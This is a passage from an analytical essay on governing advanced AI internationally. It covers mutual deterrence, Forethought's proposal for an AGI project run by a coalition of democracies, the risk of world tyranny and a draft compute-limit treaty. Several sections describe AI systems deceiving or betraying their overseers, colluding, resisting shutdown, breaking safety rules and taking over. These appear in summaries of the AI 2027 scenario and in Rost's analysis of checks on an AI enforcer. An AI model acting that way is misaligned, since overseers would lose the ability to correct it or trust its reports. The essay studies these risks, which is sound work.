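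Neither government agreed in writing to limit its own AI or to help enforce limits on anyone else. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent argued that American laboratories must stay ahead because this is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two governments were still far from ruling jointly, but a working incident channel could help with controlled escalation, the third condition for MAIM.

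### If the two fell out

Dante argued that two rulers of equal rank need a third to judge between them, and joint rule would have no such judge. If the United States and China quarrelled, each might offer chips and powerful models to other countries to win their support, and the limits they had enforced together could quickly collapse. Any project that either power had paused could restart.

The United States and China could quarrel over Taiwan. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States must act correctly on Taiwan to avoid serious upheaval in relations. A war there would probably halt most of the world's production of advanced chips. That would slow AI development, but each side would also have more reason to use the chips it already had for military AI.

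An election could also end the arrangement. The two governments held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that it did not continue after the administration changed in Washington.

### A suspected breakout

Suppose two blocs, A and B, have both banned AI training runs above a certain size, and each enforces the ban on its own territory. A discovers that B cannot account for 20,000 advanced chips, and satellite images show an unmarked building that draws enough power to run them. B's records may be wrong, or B may be secretly trying to train a system above the limit.

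A's analysts think there is a 5% chance that B would cheat in any given year. They expect to see evidence like this in 80% of the years when B cheats and 10% of the years when it does not. In 1,000 such years, B would cheat in 50, and the evidence would appear in 40 of those. It would also appear in 95 of the other 950. So when the evidence appears, the chance that B is cheating is 40 in 135, or about 30%.

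A asks to inspect the building, and B refuses. A cheating B would always refuse, but an honest B would also refuse 40% of the time, because the inspectors might learn military secrets. B would therefore refuse in all 40 of the cheating years and 38 of the honest ones, so a refusal raises the chance that B is cheating to about 51%.

Suppose a successful breakout would do A 100 units of harm. Secret sabotage does A 5 units of harm and stops 70% of breakouts. A missile strike stops 90% but does A 40 units of harm even if B is innocent, because it could start a wider war.

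| What A does | Expected loss before B refuses (30%) | Expected loss after B refuses (51%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 30 | 51 |
| Sabotages the site secretly | 14 | 20 |
| Launches missiles | 43 | 45 |

Sabotage is A's best choice in both cases, as supporters of MAIM would hope, although A would often be attacking an innocent rival. But if B has made its site immune to sabotage, A must choose between waiting and launching missiles. Waiting is the better choice until B refuses, after which A does better to attack. An honest government that refuses in order to protect its secrets could therefore provoke a missile strike.

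The result depends on how much A would lose by striking. If the loss were 60 instead of 40, A would attack only if it thought cheating was at least 67% likely. If the loss were more than 90, as it might be against a nuclear-armed bloc, A would never attack. B could then build behind its defences with little to fear.

The incident channel could help if B used it to explain the missing chips before A decided whether B was cheating. Agreeing beforehand on routine inspections, with safeguards for military secrets, would help more. An honest B would then have little reason to refuse an inspection, so a refusal would be much stronger evidence of cheating. A world authority could order the inspection without B's consent, but if B's army guarded the building, the authority would also have to decide whether to risk a war.

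## A government that grows out of the first powerful AI project

Two blocs can deter each other only while neither is far ahead. If one AI project gained a decisive strategic advantage, its owners could end up governing the world.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how this could happen. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of superintelligence, published the note as work in progress. It concerns the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. The argument has three steps:

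1. The project decides whom its AI obeys. Developers train an AI to follow a written constitution, and the project's board would probably keep the power to interpret and change that document. The board would then control the AI and every system the AI went on to build.
2. The AI rapidly improves itself. This "intelligence explosion" turns AGI into superintelligence and gives the project a decisive strategic advantage before anyone else can react.
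3. The project uses its advantage. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It could also persuade or pay other governments to do what it wanted.

The project's leaders could still give power back, for example by publishing the model, but that would be their choice.

Forethought thinks a private company's project is the least likely to grow into a world government, because the company's own government is much stronger and could take it over. No higher authority could take over a government project, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until that government shared its AI. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be the hardest to stop.

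### Whether the conditions would hold

The first condition is that the developers have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI do what they intend. The UN panel found that current training can produce agents that knowingly break safety rules, which suggests that they have not solved it. If they built a superintelligence anyway, the AI might rule instead of the project. Rendall and colleagues think every analysis of an AI race should include this possibility.

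Progress would also have to be fast, last long enough, and happen mostly inside one project. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

But fast progress could soon run into limits. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, gives an example in which AI makes research 100 times faster. If human researchers would need five to ten years to reach hard limits, the AI would reach them in 18 to 37 days. A rival one month behind would catch up by reaching the same limits a month after the leader.

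If the limits are further away, a short lead could be decisive. At 50 times the normal pace of research, a one-month lead equals about four years of ordinary progress. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that chip production and algorithms can still improve by many orders of magnitude.

Several companies are now competing for the lead, but a government could quickly end that competition within its borders and concentrate development in one project. In AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three American companies are only a month apart when the president uses emergency powers to move most of the leader's computing power to a competitor. In *AI 2027*, a similar order raises one company's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. A government could not end competition from a foreign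 rival this way.

The last condition is that nobody stops the project in time. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. He argues that nobody could rehearse a disarming first strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. He adds that even a country with a huge economic lead could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear power.

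The security analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made a similar case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, gives the example of a first strike that destroys 95% of an enemy's arsenal. Against a country with 600 warheads, roughly China's number in 2025, that would leave 30, and few leaders would take that risk.

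*Against racing to AGI* is less confident. AI might locate missiles and submarines, and autonomous weapons might destroy command centres before anyone could order retaliation. Fearon's argument is also strongest against invasion. A superintelligence that could manipulate a government, or quietly take over its computers, might never prompt that government to launch its missiles.

If nuclear deterrence holds, it protects only the countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally with them. A project could still dominate the other countries. It would then govern much of the world but not rival nuclear powers, which are among the states most able to build dangerous AI.

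### Forethought's design for the project

Forethought makes six tentative recommendations for anyone who takes this scenario seriously. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), also from Forethought, turns them into a draft treaty.

| Recommendation | Main reason | In the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lead the project | Company rules are not designed for political power, and a chief executive could become a dictator | Governments hire companies to build the AI |
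| Several governments share control | If one becomes authoritarian, the others can resist | Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders |
| The coalition consists of democracies | The United States would not give up enough power for a global democracy | Nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany |
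| The arrangement is temporary | People could design a better one later, with AI's help | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner |
| Votes are weighted and fixed | Small countries do not get outsized power, and no country can gain votes by growing | The United States has 52% |
| Outsiders get benefits and assurances | They have less reason to steal models, neglect safety or attack | Shares in the profits, access to AI, and a promise to respect their sovereignty |

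MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) defend shared control with a calculation in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a forum version of the first note. If there were a 20% chance that a democratic leader would try to turn the project into an autocracy, and four leaders had to conspire to do it, the chance would be 0.2^4, or 0.16%.

This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, although the same political movement might bring several of them to power. It also does not fit the draft treaty very well, because the United States would have 52% of the votes and could make ordinary decisions alone. It would need the other founders only for major decisions, such as whom the AI obeys. Half the data centres would also be on US soil. The draft therefore gives every founder access to off-switches, which still need research, and divides the encrypted model among them.

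### The trade-off over votes

Forethought acknowledges a drawback to the recommendation on votes. After AGI, a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, perhaps by creating digital citizens. Suppose country A has 300 million people, B and C have 100 million each, and B then grows to 600 million.

| Voting rule | Shares of A, B and C before | Shares after B grows |
|---|---|---|
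| One country, one vote | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| One person, one vote | 60%, 20%, 20% | 30%, 60%, 10% |
| Weighted by population, then fixed | 60%, 20%, 20% | 60%, 20%, 20% |

If every person has a vote, B takes control by adding citizens. Fixing each country's share of the votes prevents this, but each of A's citizens then has six times as much voting power as each of B's. A compromise would let a country's share rise by at most one percentage point a year. B would then need 31 years to get a majority, which would give the others time to change the rules.

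### The Intelsat precedent

Forethought's model for a temporary charter is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology to build the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to build or allow ground stations.

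Intelsat's members signed interim agreements in 1964, two years after the United States committed itself by law to a global satellite system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block them forever.

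The United States promised to renegotiate later in exchange for control at the start, and it kept that promise. New terms took effect in 1973 and capped its share of the votes at 40%, and the American company that managed the system had to hand over that role by 1979.

With Intelsat, then, a dominant country did give up control on schedule. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, whereas an AGI project's lead might grow. Forethought concedes that the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. Intelsat also had no means of suppressing a competitor, and the Soviet Union launched a rival network in 1971. An AGI project with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to renegotiate and prevent anyone from leaving to start a rival project.

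American allies have one advantage they lacked in 1964. The United States depends on them for advanced chips and chipmaking machines, so they could demand firm guarantees before AGI exists. Their bargaining power might disappear soon afterwards.

### Everyone outside the coalition

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, or roughly 9% of humanity. Other countries, including China, could join later on lesser terms. Forethought admits that the membership is "unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks a fairer coalition may be impossible.

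It also offers a reason why the injustice might matter less than it seems. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from there to the whole world adds only about two more. Counting in orders of magnitude may be sensible if the aim is a diversity of moral views, but it is a poor way to weigh people's claims to a say in their own government, because it treats the exclusion of several billion people as a small loss.

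Under the draft treaty, those outside the project would have to stop their largest training runs or lose all trade related to AI. If the project later became a world government, it would rule them even though they had never agreed to join.

Foreign governments might therefore attack the project before it was finished. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, argues that Fearon's commitment problem makes such a war a serious risk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the term "trampling" for what these governments fear, which is that the leading state would destroy their country's independence. The paper notes that a decisive strategic advantage would require demanding technical conditions, but foreign governments might be extremely worried anyway.

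A share of the profits would make an attack less attractive. A promise to respect sovereignty would be less of a deterrent, because outsiders could not enforce it. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario includes an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre, followed by nuclear threats from Russia and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works at the AI Futures Project, finds the scenario's pace a bit too fast but notes that similar upheavals often occur in the group's simulation exercises.

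### A government that arrives after the danger

A world government that grows out of the first powerful AI project would also come too late to prevent the first loss of control. The project gains its power by building the dangerous AI, so it would have to take that risk before it could become a government. After that, it could shut down later projects.

The draft treaty would help earlier, since members would need permission for any training run above 10^27 FLOP. But that limit would come from an agreement among sovereign states, before any world government existed. Forethought hopes that a monopoly would also give the coalition time to pause at dangerous moments. To secure its lead, however, the coalition would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise, which would bring AGI sooner. The trade-off is worthwhile only if the coalition actually uses its lead to slow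 down.

### An AI that enforces the law

AI might also make a world government unnecessary by enforcing a treaty itself. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each have a superintelligence and are close to war. The two AIs negotiate a peace treaty and design a third system, Consensus-1, to enforce it. No later order or retraining can stop Consensus-1 from enforcing the treaty.

Factories then switch to making chips that can run only AI that obeys the treaty. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so neither can gain by backing out halfway, and international monitors check the work. Once both countries have replaced most of their chips, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to defeat the machines on its own territory.

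In theory, this would solve the commitment problem, because a government's own AI would refuse to help it break its promise. But this could also go wrong, as it does in the scenario when China's AI secretly betrays its own government, whose leaders see only a decoy version of the deal. China's government falls in 2030, and countries join a world government that uses the UN's name but is obviously under American control.

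In the other ending, both AIs have goals their makers never intended. The monitors correctly confirm that the Americans have installed Consensus-1, but they cannot establish what it will eventually do. It serves the AIs' goals and later kills nearly everyone.

*AI 2027* is fiction, so it cannot show how likely any of this is. The AI Futures Project calls it a forecast rather than a recommendation. In *AI 2040*, the group instead recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040.

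Scher and Thiergart consider a more modest version, in which developers train ordinary AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for systems like those of 2024. It may be extremely difficult for much more capable systems, because it is close to the general problem of alignment. An AI powerful enough to enforce a treaty against everyone would therefore also be the hardest to trust.

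### Who could check the enforcer

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines an AI that is far more capable than any human institution but has a limited legal role, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Human institutions could suspend or replace the AI, and they would have to renew its mandate regularly. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

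Even so, the arrangement fails four of Rost's six tests. Citizens could not follow the AI's reasons, so they could not judge whether its power was legitimate. They could not effectively resist its decisions. Its successes would tempt governments to give it more tasks, and if it failed, everything that depended on it would fail too. Whether it could pass the other two tests, accountability and willingness to accept correction, depends on technical problems that nobody has solved.

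Human institutions usually have several separate checks. Legislators who cannot follow a central bank's reasoning can still compare inflation with its target, question the bank's governor and appoint someone else. If three such checks are independent and each misses an abuse 20% of the time, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But Rost argues that each check depends on the overseers' ability to judge the institution's performance. If a superintelligence could deceive them about its performance, all the checks could fail together, which would raise the chance of missing the abuse to 20%.

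The power to switch the AI off would help only if the AI could not or would not prevent the shutdown. Training it to accept shutdown is part of the alignment problem, and nobody has demonstrated a design that could contain such a capable system if it resisted.

Rost suggests using several AIs with different goals to check one another. This would remove the single point of failure, but the AIs might collude, as they do in *AI 2027*. Rost also suggests restricting the AI to areas where people can judge the results themselves. Enforcing a limit on compute might be one such area, because inspectors could check the AI's findings through compute accounting. That job may not need a superintelligence. A weaker system that people understood could find breaches and leave a court or government to decide how to respond.

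## The danger of a world tyranny that cannot be undone

People living under a bad national government can flee abroad, seek help from other countries or wait for the regime to fall. Critics of world government fear that none of this would work under a world tyranny. They argue that an authority strong enough to control AI everywhere would also be strong enough to oppress everyone. No other state would exist to shelter refugees, show that life could be better or support a rebellion. The government could use AI to watch the population and to replace the soldiers and police who might otherwise change sides. One mistake could then lead to lock-in, where the political order becomes practically impossible to change.

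### Kant's despotism

Kant made an early version of this objection, but he did not expect the tyranny to last. He thought laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes his warning that it would end in "the graveyard of freedom". He objected to rule by a single unaccountable power, not to a world republic.

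In Kant's time, an order from Europe could take months to reach Asia, and distant officials could quietly ignore it. Kant expected this weakness to destroy a universal despotism. A modern government can send orders instantly, and AI could check whether every official had carried them out, so a despotism would no longer collapse for that reason.

### How much power it takes to control AI

Bostrom describes the surveillance that a world government might need if a new technology let one person destroy a city. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the sound and pictures in real time. If it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic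 output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks it might even save money by preventing ordinary crime.

Controlling AI would take much less than this as long as dangerous systems needed large data centres. Inspectors could watch chip factories and power lines and leave people's homes alone. But if better algorithms eventually let someone train a dangerous system on only a few chips, the authority would have to watch people instead, and the tyranny objection would become stronger.

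The authority would also need force. A body that only counted chips would be too weak to oppress anybody or to stop a nuclear-armed state from building a forbidden system. An authority strong enough to defeat the United States or China could defeat any other opponent, including citizens with a just complaint. So the critics are right that controlling AI everywhere requires enough power for tyranny, at least if a great power resists.

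Bostrom expects that many citizens would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after attacks had ruined a few great cities. He worries that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the rulers might never allow an experiment that could show a better way to live.

### Nowhere else to go

In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the legal scholar Ilya Somin opposes world government, though not out of nationalism, since he supports free trade and nearly open borders. He values what he calls "foot voting", choosing a government by moving to another country, because migrants decide which government they live under, while a single vote almost never decides an election. Foot voting would be impossible under a world government because there would be no other government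 to move to.

Somin argues that people who never emigrate also benefit from the existence of other countries. The example of the West helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe, and governments that compete for workers and investment have a reason to avoid bad policies. Rival states also deter one another from using nuclear weapons. If a world government held all the nuclear weapons and became a tyranny, it could destroy a rebellious city without fearing retaliation.

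He concedes that a world government might let people move more freely between its regions, which would help them escape a bad regional government but not a bad central one. An authority limited to AI would preserve more of what he values, since people could still leave a country over its taxes or censorship.

A democratic constitution might prevent a world tyranny, but most of the world's people have little experience of stable democracy. Somin thinks the world's average political development is closer to Germany's in 1933 or Russia's in 1917 than to that of today's Western democracies. According to 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, about half of all countries are autocracies, so an assembly with one vote per country might begin without a democratic majority.

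### Why earlier tyrannies ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examines how long such a regime might last. He asks why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century, which tried to remake the whole of society, were so short-lived. Military defeat ended Nazi rule, and the Soviet Union and China changed because later leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth. Caplan rejects economic failure as an explanation, because Stalin and Mao were secure in power while millions starved.

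Caplan thinks new leaders softened these regimes mainly because freer countries existed beside them. High officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might become easy to conquer. In a totalitarian world state, officials would have no better society to look at, and the state could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it.

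Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would prolong such a regime. After Stalin's death, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep Soviet citizens afraid. The greater danger to the rulers is secret sceptics who rise to the top, as Gorbachev arguably did. Caplan suggests that brain scans or genetic tests could screen them out, and that life-extending medicine could keep a dictator in power indefinitely.

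AI could do more to entrench a tyranny than Caplan imagined. 80,000 Hours names three forces that have ended totalitarian rule (foreign rivals, domestic resistance and changes of leader or values) and explains how AI might weaken each. AI could give one government a huge military lead, find and crush its opponents, and keep pursuing a dictator's aims after his death, with error correction to stop those aims from drifting. Automated forces would also obey orders that people might refuse. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to reverse Gorbachev's reforms, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

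The dictator would first have to solve alignment, and if he failed, he might lose power to the AI. That is one reason to doubt that human tyranny could last forever, though his subjects might be no better off under the AI. 80,000 Hours guesses that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to entrench his rule permanently would have a 5% chance of success.

Stuart Armstrong, who helped to create the racing model, calls a stable world tyranny an existential risk in his online essay *Singleton*. He classes it with human extinction because it would "permanently and drastically curtail" humanity's potential. But he also thinks, from an informal reading of history, that dictatorships are not very stable. Regimes seem most likely to get worse just after a violent change, and are unlikely to get much worse after the first few generations of leaders. A post on the economics website Econlib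 also doubts that such regimes last, arguing that factional fights within the ruling party would destabilise most totalitarian regimes.

Armstrong recognises that this history comes almost entirely from countries that had neighbours. He suggests studying isolated societies such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who kept most foreigners out for over two centuries. Japan's isolation ended only after American warships arrived in 1853, and a world government would face no foreign power that could intervene in this way.

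### Ways to restrain the authority

Supporters of a world authority can propose safeguards against tyranny, but the safeguards must still let the authority enforce its rules in every state. If one capable country were exempt, it could build the AI that the others had given up.

A federal constitution could divide power between a legislature, courts and inspectors. This need not weaken enforcement, because a court could still order the closure of a data centre in any country. Dividing power between countries is riskier, because it could bring back the great-power veto. Somin adds that the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, and that constitutional limits often give way in a crisis. A serious AI accident could therefore weaken the limits on a world government.

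An authority limited to AI would have no power over religion, schools or most taxes, but if it could switch off advanced chips, it could threaten any country whose hospitals and banks depended on them. Its influence would grow as AI did more of the world's work. Somin warns that a world government under another name might be more dangerous than an open one, because voters would be slower to notice what it had become.

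An expiry date, like the one Forethought recommends for an AI project, would limit how long the authority lasted without reducing its reach during that time. But an authority stronger than its members could refuse to disband, and AI might still be dangerous when its term ended. A temporary authority is most useful if researchers can develop safe AI or good defences before then.

Members could keep their own armed forces to resist a tyrant. This is the strongest protection against oppression, but members with nuclear weapons could also use them to protect an illegal AI project.

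The political scientist Daniel Deudney's theory of republican security is a more ambitious version of this idea. He considers anarchy and unchecked central rule equally serious threats to people's safety. His alternative, which he calls negarchy, is an order that binds armed groups together so closely that each restrains the others. His main example is the United States before the Civil War, when the states kept militias and the federal government had only a small army.

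Deudney and Singh applied this republican approach to superintelligence in 2024. The approach gives a reason not to let anyone, including a world authority, control a superintelligence that nobody else can restrain. Rost uses a related republican idea, non-domination, to judge AI enforcers. On that view, people with an all-powerful ruler are unfree even if the ruler is kind, because they depend on the ruler staying kind.

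For AI, mutual restraint could mean that states open their data centres to one another and no large training run starts without several independent approvals. If the common body could stop dangerous projects but not build powerful AI itself, a tyrant would gain less by capturing it. Mutual restraint is probably the best of the safeguards, but it works best among states that agree to it. Deudney's own example broke down in the Civil War, when militias helped the seceding states fight the union.

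### Comparing capture with catastrophe

Armstrong points out that showing one design is safer than another is not enough. A transparent world government may be better than a secretive one, but both could be more dangerous than the risks they remove, or both less dangerous. The decision requires comparing the chance of tyranny with the reduction in other risks.

Suppose that a world authority has a yearly chance *p* of irreversible capture, meaning that people take control of it and nobody can remove them. The chance of capture within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 0.5%, the chance is 39% over a century. Somin makes a similar calculation for ordinary dictatorship, with a yearly chance of 1%, and gives the risk over a century as 37%. The risk is in fact 63%, because 37% is the chance that democracy survives.

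Nobody knows the right value of *p*. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. In his chapter, he also estimates the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and 25% if it falls to one. Spread evenly over the thousand years, 25% would mean a yearly chance of about 0.03%, or 2.8% over a century. The yearly chance after unification could be higher, since the countries might unite only late in the period. These figures are guesses, but the 250-fold difference between 0.1% and 25% shows how much Caplan thinks the risk depends on having more than one country.

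Let *A* be the reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe, *C* the chance of capture, and *L* how bad lock-in would be relative to that catastrophe. The authority is worth having if *A* is greater than *C* × *L*. The table shows how large *A* must be, in percentage points, if *p* is 0.5%.

| How long the authority lasts | Lock-in half as bad as an AI catastrophe | Equally bad | Twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
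| 10 years | 2.4 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 years | 7.0 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
| 100 years | 19.7 | 39.4 | 78.8 |

If the authority cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, *A* would be 15 points. If lock-in and catastrophe were equally bad, that reduction would justify 10 or even 30 years of world authority, but not 100. If lock-in were twice as bad, it would justify only the 10-year authority. But with a yearly capture risk of 0.1%, the chance of capture over a century would be 9.5%, so the 15-point reduction would justify all 100 years if the two outcomes were equally bad.

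The table may overstate the benefits of short terms. An authority that only postponed a catastrophe until its term ended would remove no risk. The yearly risk of tyranny may also be highest at the start, as Armstrong's reading of history implies. If it began at 0.5% and halved every 20 years, the total over a century would be only 13%, but about 7 points of that would come in the first 20 years. An expiry date would then reduce the risk of tyranny by less than the table suggests.

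People who disagree about world government often disagree about *A*. In 2008, Caplan wrote that uniting against threats to humanity might be "the greater threat", but also that nuclear war was the only danger in the book that gave him pause. If the danger from AI is that small, almost any risk of tyranny outweighs it. Someone who now puts the risk from AI at 20% could accept his view of tyranny and still reach the opposite conclusion.

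A world authority might also be bad at preventing catastrophe. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom, concludes that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. One reason to take this seriously, from Caplan's chapter, is that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Under a world tyranny, an engineer who noticed that the authority's own AI was deceiving its operators might keep quiet. But Caplan also notes that such regimes can be very effective once they take a danger seriously, so tyranny would not always make AI harder to control.

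How bad lock-in would be is partly a moral question. A tyranny would leave billions of people alive, and some of their descendants might still escape it, but 80,000 Hours thinks a permanent one could be as bad as extinction or worse. Anyone who agrees should accept a world authority only if it would be very short-lived or would greatly reduce the danger from AI.

### Lock-in without a world government

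The comparison so far understates the risk of lock-in under separate states because it counts only lock-in caused by an AI catastrophe. An AI that escaped human control and took over could create an order that nobody could change. A dictator could also use AI to entrench his rule at home and then dominate other countries. 80,000 Hours thinks the capture of one great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

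Suppose there were a 10% chance that such a dictator would come to rule the world over the next century, and a world authority would prevent this. A capture risk of 39% would then add only 29 percentage points to the total risk of lock-in. If lock-in and an AI catastrophe were equally bad, the authority would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 29 points instead of 39. The correction may be much smaller than 10 points, since 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism by any route at below 1% over roughly the next century.

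Rival blocs might be no safer than a world state. Caplan argues that a few totalitarian powers could be nearly as stable as one, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, because officials who looked abroad would see only more poverty and fear. His argument therefore favours a world with many independent countries, some of them free. If one country fell to an AI-enabled dictatorship, its people might still have somewhere to flee, and its officials would still see better conditions abroad.

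## Whether agreements among sovereign states could do the job instead

If sovereign states could control dangerous AI by agreement, nobody would have to risk a world tyranny. They might do it through a treaty that the members enforce themselves, a specialised agency with inspectors, or a coalition that controls chips and markets and presses other countries to join.

### Treaty, agency or coalition

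Under a self-enforced treaty, members promise to respect a limit, watch one another and punish violators. The United States and the Soviet Union handled their missile treaties this way. This arrangement needs no new institution, but a strong violator may have little to fear.

An agency adds inspectors who work for all the members. In 2023 Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Others suggested copying the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets aviation safety standards and audits how well states apply them. A country can refuse entry to aircraft from a state that falls short. Members of an AI agency could likewise refuse to sell chips to a country that failed its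 audit.

Chesterman recounts that campaigners in the 1930s and 1940s wanted to put aviation and atomic energy under international control, with an international air force to keep the peace. States accepted only modest oversight, through the ICAO and the IAEA, and kept the power to punish. An AI agency would probably have to work on the same terms.

A coalition does not need every state's agreement, because it can withhold things that outsiders want. But its members may have different goals. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, it drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, and both have resisted parts of the policy. A coalition without China could slow Chinese AI development but could not inspect it.

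### The draft agreement of 2025

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that combines all three arrangements and that the United States and China would lead together. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

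An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. It would appoint the head of a technical body that ran the system day to day. In an emergency, this official could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The table shows the rules for training and how long 16 H100 chips would need to reach each level. The times assume the chips run at half their full speed and use low-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles the operations per second.

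| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only methods on an approved list | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | More than 2 years |
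| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban | More than 73 days |

The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP of training compute, well below what today's leading models use. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using them, but nobody could train a successor on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly to leave a margin for better algorithms.

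Under the proposed agreement, members would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site and enter it in a register, which they would update every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but would need permission to move them. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Factories that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan makes most of these chips but might not be able to sign, so the proposal is for it to declare itself bound, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

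The draft also restricts research on better general-purpose AI, faster AI chips and ways to train models outside monitored sites. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing work on prohibited topics. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked in these fields. The paper estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Its main precedent is an American law of 1946 that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even in private. The courts have never settled whether this law violates freedom of speech.

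Countries that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips or the machines for making them, though they could still rent monitored computing power from members. This would give them a reason to join. If a country inside or outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. It would have to explain itself publicly, take no territory and stop once the danger had passed. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence under the UN Charter. But the Charter refers to self-defence after an armed attack, and a country that never signed the agreement has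 not consented to its terms.

A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It would still face protective actions if it later started a forbidden project. These terms are much stricter than those of the nuclear treaty, but they rely on the departing state's cooperation. If that state kept 100,000 H100s and ran them at 40% of full speed, it could perform 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in 29 days. The proposal allows this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. It estimates that if states destroyed the chips and the factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

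### A world authority for everyone except two

States normally decide for themselves what their companies may build, what their scientists may study and whom they admit to their military sites. The draft would take away much of this power, but not equally.

| Decision | An ordinary member | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a medium-sized training run may go ahead on its territory | Both powers must approve | Each needs the other's approval |
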